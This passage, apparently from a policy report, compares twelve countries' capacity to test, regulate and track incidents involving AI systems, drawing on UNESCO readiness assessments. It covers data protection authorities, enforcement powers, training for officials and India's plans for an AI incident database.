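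The Daily Star's *Bangladesh’s low AI readiness puts young workforce at risk* reports a World Bank finding that many highly educated AI researchers from South Asia have emigrated. A count of doctorates awarded at home would include them, even though a regulator there could no longer easily hire them.

*Shaping the national discourse on artificial intelligence* (Thiga, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Google and IBM all have research labs in Nairobi, and that foreign governments and multinational companies pay for most of Kenya's AI research. The government's research fund issued a call for AI proposals in 2025, but foreign funding is often larger. The labs train people and work on models for local languages, which could greatly help a future testing team. But if a Kenyan regulator wanted independent advice about a Google product, some of the best-qualified people in the country might work for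 Google or depend on its grants.

### Computing power for testing

Several reports identify a shortage of computing power. Bangladesh's report lists limited computing capacity among the country's main challenges, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Bangladesh launches national roadmap for ethical, inclusive and rights-based AI development*. Cambodia has little modern data centre capacity. Kenya has nine data centres, most of them in Nairobi. India is again the exception. While its assessment was under way, an official spoke of raising publicly available computing power to 34,000 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, according to The Mainstream's *India Undergoes AI Readiness Review Using UNESCO’s Global Framework*.

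How much the shortage of computing power matters depends on the kind of test. When a team tests a chatbot through the company's website or programming interface, the model runs on the company's computers, so the team needs an internet connection, an account and money for usage fees. Officials in Dhaka could ask a foreign chatbot several hundred questions in Bangla despite Bangladesh's lack of computing power. They would mainly need people to write the questions and mark the answers.

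Other tests do require chips. Some companies let anyone download their models, and a team that wants to test its own copy has to run it. The largest of these models need several expensive chips at once. Having a copy also allows deeper tests, such as retraining the model to see how easily someone could remove its safeguards. A university without chips could rent them abroad, but that costs money and may be awkward if the test data are confidential. A country report that mentions only "limited computing capacity" doesn't show which of these tests the country could do.

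### What officials know

The findings about officials are mostly short descriptions without numbers. In Chile, UNESCO reports "substantial knowledge gaps in the governance of technology in the public sector" and traces them to poor coordination between ministries over the quality and sharing of data. "Knowledge gaps" could mean that officials don't know how AI systems work, or that they don't know which ministry is responsible for them. Training might fix the first problem but would do little for the second.

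Namibia's report is more specific. It identifies "gaps in AI expertise among policymakers" and a need to enforce regulations effectively, as quoted in van der Walt's *Namibia lacks policy, infrastructure to be AI-ready*. The report also urges rigorous testing of AI systems in critical infrastructure, one of the few mentions of testing in the findings on the twelve countries.

Several bodies also share responsibility for digital policy in Namibia. CIPIT's *African Strategies for Tapping into Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a reading of the report by a research centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, lists the ICT ministry, the communications regulator, the education ministry, the research commission and the Office of the Prime Minister. If each needed its own AI specialists, Namibia would have to divide a very small group among five bodies. The research commission has tried to pool expertise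 instead. It recruited experts for committees that advise on research, data and skills, according to Peters and colleagues. These experts can explain a problem to officials, but as part-time advisers they are unlikely to have weeks to spend testing a system.

The Cambodian summary gives more indirect evidence about expertise. It says the country "is not represented in AI standardisation bodies", the international groups that write technical standards on matters such as how to measure an AI system's accuracy or manage its risks. Countries send specialists to these groups' meetings, so Cambodia's absence could mean that it has too few specialists, no money for their travel, or different priorities. Whatever the reason, Cambodian officials miss a chance to learn how other countries test AI, and they have no say in whether the standards suit a language like Khmer.

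India's report recommends mandatory, routine AI training across the public sector, according to Outlook Business. The questionnaire's focus on digital skills courses for officials may have shaped this recommendation. If it had asked how many engineers work for India's regulators, the report might have recommended hiring engineers.

Three other governments have started training officials since their assessments:

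- In Kenya, senior officials have taken an online course on AI and digital transformation in government, which UNESCO and the University of Oxford launched in November 2025. They take it through the Kenya School of Government, according to Joint SDG Fund's *Kenya Accelerates Governance-Led AI Transformation* (2026).
- In Egypt, more than 90 civil servants from 25 ministries attended AI literacy sessions, according to AI Spectrum India's *UNESCO trains Egyptian civil servants in responsible AI governance*. That is fewer than four people per ministry.
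- In Bangladesh, UNESCO and the government held a three-day course in June 2026 for senior officials, procurement staff and ministries' ICT contacts. The assessment had identified a need to build capacity among policymakers, according to Bangla Outlook's *Bangladesh strengthens civil service capacity for ethical AI governance* (2026).

These courses may be useful, particularly the one in Bangladesh, because it included the people who buy AI systems. In three days, a procurement officer could learn to ask a vendor which version of a product it tested, in which languages, and who marked the results. Learning to check the vendor's answers would take longer. The Egyptian sessions were partly about using AI for everyday office work, which has even less to do with examining a model.

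There is also little evidence so far of what the courses have changed. The Joint SDG Fund's *Global Training in Kenya Strengthens Public Sector Leadership for AI* (2026) presents the views of Cecilia Mutua, the director of data governance at Kenya's ICT department, on the value of investing in people, but she was a participant and the fund backed the programme. It would be better evidence if a ministry rejected or renegotiated an AI purchase because its staff had learned what questions to ask.

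Bangladesh also has a team with more hands-on skills, the government computer incident response team, which deals with cyberattacks. Sultana and colleagues mention it as an example of the country's operational capacity. Security specialists know how to probe a system for weaknesses and document what they find, so they could be a good starting point for a team that tests AI. They would still need to learn other kinds of testing, since a chatbot can recommend a dangerous dose of a drug without anyone having attacked it.

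### Why India's talent may not reach its regulators

India is the clearest case in which government expertise may not match national talent. It is among the strongest countries in the world for AI talent, but its report calls for basic measures such as regular AI training for officials and a comprehensive legal gap analysis. Telecom Live's *India's AI ambition risks outrunning its readiness* draws a similar contrast from two international indices. One places India among the top three countries for its AI ecosystem, and the other ranks it 27th for government readiness, with middling results for regulation and public-sector capability.

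This evidence has limits. Ranking 27th in the world is not bad, and even skilled civil servants might benefit from compulsory training. The sources don't give the number of AI engineers at any Indian regulator. They support the conclusion that India's talent is not a good guide to its regulators' expertise, but they don't establish that the regulators are short of staff.

There are good reasons to expect a gap between a country's AI talent and its regulators' expertise. Technology companies usually pay engineers more than governments do and offer them better equipment. Civil service rules may favour general administrators over specialists, and a regulator without engineers may not know what kind to recruit. Training more graduates doesn't remove these obstacles, but a modest change in where they work would make a large difference. The Indian government supports 13,500 students in AI research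 and training. If one in a hundred later joined a regulator or a public testing body, that would be 135 people.

A small country might have an advantage in recruiting AI experts. Namibia has few AI specialists, but the research commission that led its assessment also coordinates research policy and recruits experts for advisory committees, so officials there may know most of the country's specialists personally. India has far more specialists, but its government has to find ways to bring them in.

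### India's AI Safety Institute

One such way is a public body that tests AI. The Indian government announced an AI Safety Institute in January 2025 and plans to link a central hub to universities and research institutes around the country. This suits India because much of its expertise is already there. A university group that works on Tamil speech recognition, for example, could test how a foreign voice assistant handles the language, and its members would not have to leave their jobs for the civil service.

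Academics in a network have little incentive to repeat the same safety test every time a company updates its model, because this rarely leads to publications. Some groups may also have grants from the companies they would test, as in Kenya. The hub therefore needs enough staff of its own to decide what to test, check the results and explain them to regulators.

UNESCO's notice of the India report's launch, published about a year after the government's announcement, lists eight groups of recommendations on legal review, guidelines for developers, datasets, procurement, the workforce and other subjects. The list does not mention the institute or the testing of models, though the full report may discuss both. The notice does include India's patent count, which is less relevant to oversight than a body tasked with testing AI.

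To judge how much the institute adds, an outsider would need to know its budget, how many technical staff it has, whether companies give it access to models before release, and which test results it has published. The same questions would apply to Namibia's proposed AI institute. Its purposes include recruiting experts and overseeing AI initiatives, and adding testing to them would be easy while the institute is still a proposal.

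### Changes since the assessments

Apart from the training courses, most of the changes have been new plans and centres. Kenya's national AI strategy for 2025–2030, which followed its 2024 assessment, recognises a shortage of advanced AI experts. It proposes a programme for AI innovators and a task force, but Thiga notes that the government has not yet set a timeline for the arrangements that would oversee it. Indonesia opened an AI Center of Excellence in July 2025, and its *National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2026) makes talent development a priority for 2025–2029. Egypt has included recommendations from its assessment in its second national AI strategy, according to Middle East AI News.

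Plans like these can take years to produce specialists. In 2022, a Namibian government task force identified a shortage of skilled workers and recommended a national AI institute. A critic writing in The Namibian (*Why Namibia's AI future won't be found in a report*) complained that the UNESCO report mostly repeats the task force's proposals, which had been on the country's to-do list for three or four years. In 2026, Peters and colleagues still listed the institute among the next steps. The complaint seems fair about the institute, although the new AI degree suggests that some of the task force's concerns have led to action.

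The table marks each country on four items. "Present" means at least one of the sources above describes the item as in place. "Planned" means a government has announced the item or a country report has recommended it. "Not addressed" means these sources have no finding on the item, although the full country report might. No country is marked "absent", because no source states that a country lacks an item entirely.

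| Country | Skills programmes for the public | AI specialists or degrees | AI training for officials | Public staff who test AI systems | Change in expertise since the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | Planned | Present | Not addressed | Not addressed | — |
| Kenya | Planned | Present, with a shortage | Present | Not addressed | National strategy; course for senior officials |
| South Africa | Present | Present | Not addressed | Not addressed | — |
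| Senegal | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | — |
| Namibia | Present | Present, with a shortage | Planned | Not addressed | National strategy in preparation |
| Egypt | Not addressed | Not addressed | Present | Not addressed | Training for more than 90 officials |
| Indonesia | Not addressed | Present, with a shortage | Not addressed | Not addressed | AI Center of Excellence; national roadmap |
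| Philippines | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | — |
| Cambodia | Planned | Present, with a shortage | Not addressed | Not addressed | — |
| Bangladesh | Not addressed | Present, with outdated courses | Present | Not addressed | Three-day course for officials |
| India | Planned | Present | Planned | Planned (AI Safety Institute) | — |
| Guatemala | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | — |

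A dash means that the sources record no change. The questionnaire does not cover staff who test AI systems, so that column is weak evidence that the countries have none. A ministry could find out quickly by asking each regulator how many of its employees have tested an AI system in the past year.

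## Regulators and enforcement powers in the country reports

If a regulator's staff find that a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, somebody still has to make the company correct it. For that, the country needs a public body whose mandate covers AI, with enforcement powers and enough people and money to use them. A record of using those powers also helps, since a company is more likely to answer a regulator that has fined others.

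The published findings on the twelve countries cover these five conditions unevenly. They usually name a body and describe its mandate, but are vaguer about its powers and include almost nothing on its staff, budget or record. None of the sources describes a regulator with general authority over AI in any of the twelve countries. In most of them, the closest equivalent is the data protection authority, if there is one.

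### Chile: an outdated law and no single authority

When Chile was assessed in 2023, its data protection law dated from 1999, and Congress had approved only four of sixty proposed amendments since then. UNESCO lists eight shortcomings, two of which matter most for foreign AI companies. It was unclear how the law applied to firms that served people in Chile from abroad, which is how the makers of frontier models reach most of their users. Enforcement was also weak, because the procedures were ineffective, the penalties were too low and the responsible authority was inadequate.

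Several organisations shared that responsibility. The Council for Transparency, whose main job is to make public bodies disclose information, also supervised how they handled personal data. Other organisations covered the private sector, each in its own field, so someone with a complaint about how a company's chatbot used personal data had no single office to approach.

No Chilean law provided for oversight of AI systems. Companies and ministries did not have to tell people that they were dealing with an AI system. Under freedom of information law, however, anyone could ask a state body which systems it used. The council and Adolfo Ibáñez University were drafting instructions on what state bodies should disclose about their algorithms, and four public institutions had already published such information as case studies.

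UNESCO recommended "maximum urgency" for two bills already before Chile's Congress. One would create a data protection agency for the public and private sectors. The other would create a national cybersecurity agency with power to supervise and penalise state bodies and private institutions. Both became law within about a year. Chile published the cybersecurity law in April 2024 and the data protection law, Law 21,719, in December 2024. The assessment was probably only part of the reason, because the data protection bill was in its final stages when the assessors described it.

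Law 21,719 gives Chile a single authority with stronger powers. It was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, after organisations had two years to prepare, and the new agency has no record yet. UNESCO also lists obstacles that the law doesn't remove, including tight public finances and a four-year presidential term that makes long-term policies hard to sustain. Both could affect the agency's annual funding.

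The government's AI bill, introduced in May 2024, combines self-regulation with risk-based rules. According to UNESCO, it sorts AI systems into four classes, from unacceptable risk to no evident risk. This works well for single-purpose software, such as a program that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose model is harder to classify because the same customer may use it both to write a wedding speech and to rank job applicants.

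### The Philippines: many departments and no lead

UNESCO held workshops in Manila, Cebu and Davao from November 2023 and handed over the Philippine report two years later (Ayson, *DOST Secretary Solidum receives UNESCO's Philippines AI Readiness Assessment Report*). Its main finding on institutions was that the trade, science and ICT departments had each issued AI strategies or roadmaps, but no single body aligned them (BABL AI, *Philippines Faces Major Hurdles but Strong Potential in UNESCO AI Readiness Report*). BusinessWorld's *PHL has yet to have its house in order for AI adoption* (2025) quotes a passage attributing the country's slow adoption of AI partly to "siloed policymaking" and outdated legal frameworks.

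The list of departments has grown since. The science department leads the national AI strategy, the education department has its own guidelines and research centre, and the economic planning department is finishing a governance framework. No statute or executive order puts any of them in charge, according to Inquirer's *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?*

A lead department would help, since companies would know whom to ask and departments could stop duplicating each other's plans. But these departments write strategies, fund research and advise schools, and if the president named one of them as the lead, it would gain no new power to demand a foreign company's test results.

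The Philippine body with such powers is the National Privacy Commission, which enforces the Data Privacy Act. Under its *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence*, issued in December 2024, the act applies whenever the development or deployment of an AI system involves personal data, including during training and testing. Law.asia's *Artificial intelligence and the law in the Philippines* describes the act as regulating AI "in a very limited sense". The commission has used its powers in other fields. In 2019, for example, it ordered more than twenty online lending apps to stop processing personal data.

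### Bangladesh: rules first, penalties later

Bangladesh's interim government issued the Personal Data Protection Ordinance on 9 October 2025, while the country's assessment was still under way. The final report came out about six weeks later and still listed stronger data protection and cybersecurity among the country's needs, according to Digital Watch's *Bangladesh unveils national roadmap for ethical AI development*.

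One reason may be that much of the ordinance did not apply at once. Privacy Laws & Business' *Bangladesh’s unconventional data privacy Ordinance* explains that it took effect immediately except for the section on chief data officers and sections 31 to 46, which cover complaints and offences. Organisations had duties towards the people whose data they held, but the provisions for handling complaints and punishing violations were not yet in force. A checklist that only records whether a country has a data protection law would miss this.

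The enforcing body, the National Data Management Authority, reports directly to the prime minister's office. Aziz (2026), in *Bangladesh's Personal Data Protection Ordinance*, calls this the ordinance's biggest structural flaw and contrasts it with EU law, under which data protection authorities must work free of government instructions. The objection is strongest when the state itself breaks the rules, because an authority that answers to the head of government is badly placed to investigate ministries, which hold a great deal of personal data and buy AI systems.

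The argument is less clear for foreign chatbots. The prime minister has little reason to shield an American or Chinese company, and a company might take a letter more seriously if the prime minister's office backed it. But a government could use its powers over data to make a company suppress criticism. An independent authority would also offer some protection against this.

The Global Network Initiative, a coalition that works on free expression and privacy, acknowledged the ambition of the Bangladeshi government's digital reforms but regretted the lack of a transparent, consultative process (*GNI Statement on Digital Policy Reforms in Bangladesh*). A new government took office after the February 2026 election, and Bangladesh has already amended the ordinance.

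Almost none of the detailed roadmaps in Bangladesh's 2019–2020 AI strategy were carried out. Policy Magazine's *Bangladesh's AI Moment* attributes this partly to political disruption, but more to the absence of binding institutional commitments. The 15 priority actions in the UNESCO report could also go unimplemented unless each has a responsible body and a budget.

### Why data protection authorities end up regulating AI

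About 38 of Africa's 55 countries have data protection laws with provisions on automated processing, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026). Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (2025) counts 35 African countries with data protection laws and only a few with AI-specific regulations. In countries that have a data protection law but no AI-specific regulations, the data protection authority often becomes the AI regulator by default.

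The data protection authority has several advantages in that role. It already exists, so nobody has to pass a law to create it. Its mandate covers personal data across industries, so it can look at both a bank's chatbot and a hospital's, whereas a banking supervisor can examine only the bank's. Most AI products also handle personal data at some point, which gives the authority a reason to ask questions about them.

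Many data protection laws also contain a rule on automated decisions. Section 71 of South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act restricts decisions that seriously affect a person and are based solely on automated profiling. The wording is broad and unclear, and the country's Information Regulator has not issued guidance on it, according to The Legal Quorum, a South African legal publication. Kenya's law has a similar rule.

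Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner has gone further than South Africa's regulator by publishing a *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Yet *AI laws and regulation in Kenya*, a guide by the law firm CMS, finds "no regulatory oversight of AI" in the country. Both can be true if oversight means a body with a mandate specifically for AI, because guidance can explain how an existing law applies to AI but can't extend that law.

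Senegal offers the best evidence of an active authority. The legal basis of its Commission for the Protection of Personal Data (CDP) dates from 2008, and the commission publishes quarterly notices of its activities. In early 2025 it examined applications for authorisation and dealt with complaints, according to CDP's *Avis trimestriel N°01-2025* (2025). Its inspections that summer included a bank, an international research organisation and several companies. Inspectors examined records and systems including personnel files, visitor registers, access controls and video surveillance (CDP's *Avis Trimestriel* (2025)).

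Tech Labari nevertheless includes Senegal among the countries that "lack enforceable laws and measurable oversight". This seems too harsh for personal data, because the CDP enforces a law and anyone can count its inspections. It is fairer for AI, which the Government of Senegal's *Stratégie nationale des données 2023-2028* names as a subject on which the country has no regulations. An inspector who has checked access to a company's camera footage knows how to demand documents and record violations, but has had no practice in testing a model.

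Kenya and South Africa have also used their powers outside AI. In 2023, South Africa's regulator fined the justice department 5 million rand after a data breach, and Kenya's commissioner fined a digital lender, a restaurant and a school. These modest cases show that the authorities can carry a case through to a penalty, even against a government department.

### What data protection law reaches in a general-purpose model

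Data protection law applies both during a chatbot's training and while people use it. Developers train the model on enormous amounts of text, some of which contains names, addresses and personal stories, so an authority can ask what legal basis the company had for collecting that text. Users also type in details about their health, money and families. The law covers how long the company keeps these messages, who sees them and whether it trains new models on them.

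The law can also apply to some of the chatbot's answers. If the chatbot invents a criminal conviction for a real person, that person may have a right to have the false information corrected. If a lender uses the model to reject loan applications without human review, a rule on automated decisions may apply, though it would mostly bind the lender, not the company that made the model.

A company can quickly delete a person's record from a database, but correcting a model is harder because what it has learned is spread across billions of numbers, and no single entry holds the false conviction. The company can filter the model's answers or retrain the model, which may be expensive and may not fully work. Specialists also disagree about whether a trained model contains personal data at all, and so whether the right to correction applies to the model or only to its output.

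Many of the worst failures involve no personal data. The chatbot in Arland that doubles the dose of a heart drug gives advice that is wrong for every patient but isn't information about any of them. The data protection authority could ask what the company does with patients' questions, but it would have no obvious legal ground for ordering the company to correct the dose. The same applies to a model that helps someone write malicious software, or one that gives worse answers in Khmer than in English. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* concludes that data protection laws are insufficient to regulate AI because they cover only the privacy of personal data.

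An authority does have one indirect way to put pressure on a company. A chatbot service can hardly operate without processing its users' accounts and messages, so an authority that can suspend this processing can in effect take the service offline. However, the conditions for lifting the suspension have to concern personal data, so a company could rewrite its privacy notice, improve its security and return with a chatbot that makes the same mistake about the heart drug.

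### The twelve countries compared

In Egypt, the communications ministry leads on AI policy. Tech Labari gives Egypt and Ethiopia its highest African scores, citing strong institutions and visible pilot projects. A single ministry can move faster than the Philippine departments. But the ministry is also responsible for promoting AI, and Egypt's 2020 data protection law puts the centre that enforces it under the same ministry. An official who found a serious fault in a system the ministry had just launched would be in an awkward position.

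Namibia and Cambodia were still writing their data protection laws when UNESCO assessed them. As van der Walt quotes it, the Namibia report treats the draft bill as groundwork and calls for specific AI regulations and a national responsible AI institute. Indonesia's 2022 data protection law provides for an enforcement body that answers to the president.

The table lists the body closest to an AI regulator in each country. "Personal data" means that the body's mandate covers AI only where the system processes personal data.

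| Country | Closest body to an AI regulator | How far its mandate reaches AI | Enforcement powers | Use of those powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | Council for Transparency (public sector); data protection agency due in December 2026 | Personal data | Weak when assessed, stronger in the new law | Not addressed |
| Kenya | Data protection commissioner | Personal data | Present | Fines |
| South Africa | Information Regulator | Personal data | Present | At least one fine |
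| Senegal | Data protection commission | Personal data | Present | Inspections |
| Namibia | Planned | Planned | Planned | None yet |
| Egypt | Data protection centre under the communications ministry | Personal data | Present in law | Not addressed |
| Indonesia | Provided for in the 2022 law | Personal data | Present in law | Not addressed |
| Philippines | National Privacy Commission | Personal data, including in training and testing | Present | Orders to stop processing |
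| Cambodia | Planned | Planned | Planned | None yet |
| Bangladesh | National Data Management Authority | Personal data | Partly delayed | Not addressed |
| India | Data Protection Board and sectoral regulators | Personal data, and AI within each sector | Present | Not addressed |
| Guatemala | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |

The table has no column for staff and budget because the sources give neither for any of these bodies. This is the most serious gap in the evidence, and it probably comes from the questionnaire, which has no questions about regulators' resources. Tech Labari finds that only a few African governments have dedicated multi-year AI budgets. Most rely on donors or on general ICT funds that officials can easily divert. A regulator that depends on such money would be unwise to start a three-year investigation.

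### A new agency, existing regulators or voluntary principles

The reports recommend different arrangements. For Chile, UNESCO proposes a specialised body with an explicit mandate to monitor how people and organisations use AI, propose better rules and carry out evaluations. It also suggests that an AI law create an independent body to audit assessments and ensure compliance.

The strongest argument for a new agency is that its mandate would cover AI systems whether or not they process personal data. It could also bring the country's few specialists together. But it takes years to pass a law, appoint a director and hire staff, and a small country might end up with another office that competes with the data protection authority for the same few engineers. UNESCO partly recognised this in Chile, where it treated the data protection and cybersecurity bills as the foundation for governing AI.

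India's report describes a system of general laws, sectoral standards and voluntary guidelines, and warns against overly prescriptive regulation. According to Telecom Live's *UNESCO flags inclusion, governance gaps in India’s AI readiness*, stakeholders supported the government's principle-based approach but wanted a clearer review of regulatory gaps and better coordination between the central government and the states.

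There is a good case for using existing regulators. A central bank can recognise an unfair loan decision, a medicines regulator knows the safe dose of a heart drug, and both can act under laws they already enforce. CIPIT's *AI Governance Landscape in the East African Region* describes how Tanzania, outside the twelve, combines a data protection regulator with separate AI frameworks for health and education. But a general-purpose model can fall partly within many regulators' fields, with no single regulator responsible for all of it. The medicines and telecoms regulators, for example, may each regard a chatbot as the other's responsibility.

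Somebody therefore has to coordinate the regulators. India has created an interministerial group for AI policy, AIGEG, but left out the Data Protection Board, the Reserve Bank, the Competition Commission and the telecoms and securities regulators, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. AIGEG's tasks include finding regulatory gaps, considering whether laws need amending and issuing guidelines for companies, according to the law firm Khaitan & Co (2026). The regulators probably know best where those gaps are, because they run into them.

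Voluntary principles cost small start-ups little to follow. They are also quick to write and easy to change, which helps because AI develops faster than most parliaments can legislate. For Chile, UNESCO recommends voluntary guidelines alongside binding law, as well as regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision with some rules relaxed. These trials could teach officials a good deal about how AI systems fail.

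Companies can ignore voluntary principles. The foreword to the Government of India's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) describes the concentration of computing power, data and models among a few global players as a critical challenge, but voluntary guidelines give the government very little leverage over those companies. Many other countries also rely on non-binding frameworks. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that, in the policy areas it reviewed, 78% of existing frameworks in the Global South were non-binding, compared with 42% in the Global North.

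For most of the twelve countries, the most practical first step is probably to give an existing authority the power to demand safety information from the makers of general-purpose models, whether or not personal data are involved. This would need only a short amendment and a few new staff, and a country could still create a separate agency later. A foreign company could refuse to answer, and countries might handle that better by acting together. Participants at a 2024 forum in Nairobi called for an East African mechanism to coordinate work on UNESCO's recommendations (UNESCO, 2024). In West Africa, IPAR's *Rapport diagnostic du cadre politique, juridique, éthique relatif à l'IA* (2026) makes recommendations for a regional AI strategy as well as national ones.

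### What governments have done since

Chile's two laws and Bangladesh's ordinance are the clearest binding changes since these countries began their assessments, and all three concern data or cybersecurity. The sources show no general AI law in force in any of the twelve countries.

Kenya has produced the most documents. The Government of Kenya's *Kenya AI Strategy 2025–2030* (2025), launched in March 2025, includes a table of the country's UNESCO results. The Kenya Bureau of Standards released a draft code of practice for AI in 2024, but CMS describes it as still unfinished and without legal force. Kambua, who writes for CIPESA, an African digital policy organisation, reports that an AI bill introduced in 2026 has raised fears of over-regulation and censorship. Until the bill passes, Kenya relies mainly on its data protection and cybercrime laws. The censorship concern deserves attention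 because a government with the power to suspend AI services for safety reasons could also use it against services that embarrass it.

South Africa has moved backwards, at least for now, by withdrawing its draft AI policy (DLA Piper, *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI policy*, 2026). The policy was meant to apply existing laws on privacy, access to information and cybercrime to AI, and it drew on UNESCO's principles and the EU's AI Act. The Information Regulator keeps its powers, but companies still have no official explanation of how section 71 applies to an AI model.

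India's position has changed the most. Its government long held that existing laws were enough. In March 2026, a parliamentary committee recommended that the government explore a comprehensive law against the misuse of AI, according to Khaitan & Co. By September, the government was saying that India might need a dedicated law. *From Guidelines to Law* (Pattanaik, 2026) argues that such a law should hold the state to the same standard as business. The telecoms regulator, which has no seat on AIGEG, published its own draft guidelines on AI in telecoms on 30 October, according to *TRAI & AI* (Rai, 2026).

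On 8 October, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI within a month. The ministry had not released it by 6 December and cited developments in advanced AI models as a reason for the delay, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). A delay of a few weeks to take account of new models is reasonable, but the models will have changed again by the time any law passes. India would therefore do better to give a regulator lasting powers to ask questions than to write detailed rules for the models of December 2026.

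## Incident reporting and redress in the country reports

Even a regulator with strong powers cannot respond to an AI failure it does not know about. Some failures are reported in the news or in complaints to an authority, but many are not.

### What an incident reporting system needs

An incident reporting system starts with a definition of an incident. *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025), from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, defines one as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, such as injury or the disruption of critical infrastructure. If the event could plausibly have led to harm but did not, the paper classes it as a hazard. Hazards are worth knowing about because they can be addressed before anyone is hurt, but they far outnumber incidents.

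The researchers' definition of an incident also includes misinformation. Almost any false statement by a chatbot might qualify, so officials would need a quick way to set minor reports aside. They have a separate category for serious incidents, such as those in which someone dies.

The system also needs people who are required or allowed to report incidents. Companies can see patterns across many users but have reasons not to report them. Users and professionals such as doctors see the harm but may not know that AI was involved.

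A public body has to receive the reports and classify similar cases the same way, wherever they occur. It must also be able to act on what it learns or refer cases to someone who can, and to publish enough for others to protect themselves.

Reporting deadlines are harder to set for AI problems than for cyberattacks. A company usually discovers an attack at a particular moment, but a chatbot's tendency to give worse medical advice in one language may emerge only after dozens of complaints. The rule therefore has to state when the reporting period begins. One option is to require a short notice as soon as the company has good reason to suspect a problem, and a fuller account later.

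### Cambodia's report and the other eleven

UNESCO's *Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report Cambodia* (2025) gives the most detail on accountability. It found that Cambodia had no specialised way for regulators and courts to request information about AI systems, no specific liability regime for harm from AI, and no specific mechanisms for monitoring and evaluating AI in the public sector.

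The legal chapter describes no procedure for AI incidents and no duty to notify anyone of a data breach, but it does not state that Cambodia lacks them. Its recommendations on new and amended laws cover data protection, procurement, criminal law and access to information, but not incident reporting.

Cambodia's government does not have to tell people when it uses AI, which UNESCO attributes to the small number of systems in use. This would make AI failures difficult to report even with a procedure in place. A person who loses a benefit because of a faulty system might complain about the decision, but would have no reason to report an AI failure.

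UNESCO also suggests that Cambodia consider appointing AI ethics officers in public institutions to oversee audits and continuous monitoring. If each ministry had one, staff and citizens would at least know where to send a report.

The published accounts of the other eleven reports are too brief to show whether the assessors looked into incident reporting. The questionnaire has no question about it, so readers can infer very little from a missing finding. Chile's report is the exception on redress, as its foreword records the gap.

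### Data breach and cyber rules as substitutes

Many of the twelve countries already have a similar reporting requirement for data breaches, meaning the loss, leak or unauthorised use of personal data. Kenya's Data Protection Act gives organisations 72 hours to tell the commissioner about a breach, and Egypt, Indonesia and the Philippines set deadlines of about the same length. South Africa's law requires notice as soon as reasonably possible. Kenya's data protection office (ODPC) has extended this duty to AI, and its *AI Guidance Note* (2026) has a section on notifying and communicating breaches.

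Cyber rules cover attacks on computer systems, and their deadlines are often shorter. Chile's 2024 cybersecurity law gives essential services three hours to send a first alert. India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, requires a report within six hours. Organisations in Bangladesh must report both data breaches and security incidents, according to the *Bangladesh Report* (2025) by the Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO), an intergovernmental body. The country's 2025 cyber ordinance has no explicit provisions on AI.

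Under these rules, governments would learn of some AI failures. If a chatbot company leaked its users' conversations, data protection authorities in several of these countries should hear about it within days. If attackers broke into a bank's AI system, the cyber agency should hear about it. But the rules would not require a report if a system gave dangerous advice, rejected qualified loan applicants or gradually became less accurate without any leak or attack.

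Cyber incident reporting systems could still be a good foundation for AI incident reporting. The offices that receive these reports have forms, staff and regular contact with companies, and extending their remit would be cheaper than starting a new office. However, cyber agencies are used to keeping reports confidential to avoid helping attackers, whereas it is often better to warn the public quickly about a faulty chatbot.

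The table's marks for breach and cyber notice are based on both national laws and the assessments. "Personal data" in the last column means people can complain to an authority or claim compensation only if the harm involves their data.

| Country | AI incident reporting | Breach or cyber notification | Redress for harm from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | Not addressed | Present | Absent when assessed |
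| Kenya | Not addressed | Present | Personal data |
| South Africa | Not addressed | Present | Personal data |
| Senegal | Not addressed | Not addressed | Personal data |
| Namibia | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Egypt | Not addressed | Present in law | Personal data |
| Indonesia | Not addressed | Present in law | Personal data |
| Philippines | Not addressed | Present | Personal data |
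| Cambodia | Not addressed | Not addressed | Absent when assessed, recommended |
| Bangladesh | Not addressed | Present | Personal data, partly delayed |
| India | Planned | Present | Personal data and deepfakes; wider route planned |
| Guatemala | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |

### India's plans for a database

India is the only one of the twelve countries with a documented plan for an AI incident database. The government think tank NITI Aayog recommended one in 2021. An IT ministry subcommittee recommended one again in a report open for public comment until January 2025, according to press coverage reposted by SFIT Library (2025). The subcommittee wanted to learn the "actual incidence of AI-related risks in India".

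Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the subcommittee, is also one of the two researchers behind the IIT Madras framework, which appeared in October 2025. The two proposals are therefore not independent, although the second is much more detailed.

Raju and Ravindran propose an independent ombudsman because India has no equivalent of CERT-In for AI incidents. The ombudsman would supervise a federated database, in which regions and sectors keep their own records and the national office can search them all. This structure suits India because hospital and bank regulators need different details about a case.

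Developers and deployers of high-risk public AI systems, and organisations that use AI in their daily operations, would have to report incidents. Citizens could report voluntarily, and software would collect Indian cases from news articles, legal documents and international databases. The ombudsman would set deadlines for reporting, checking and publishing incidents, and would audit the database periodically. Sector regulators could then fine those responsible or take a system out of service.

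An independent ombudsman would have less reason than a ministry to hide failures of government AI. But sector regulators would still control penalties, so the ombudsman could do little about a general-purpose chatbot if each regulator considered it another's responsibility.

The Government of India made AI incident systems a medium-term goal in its November 2025 guidelines. In a summary dated 15 February 2026, it scheduled the groundwork for the short term and an operating database for the medium term. It is unclear whether the database, which NITI Aayog first suggested five years ago, has opened since.

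India's government plans to develop a risk framework based on evidence of real harm in the country in the short term, but the incident database that would supply much of that evidence comes later. Even a simple public form and a spreadsheet would give the people drafting the framework some evidence to start with.

UNESCO launched India's country report the day after that summary. Its list of the report's recommendations includes an evidence-based review of risks and laws, but not an incident database. The review could be a reason to build a database, since it will need records of what has gone wrong.

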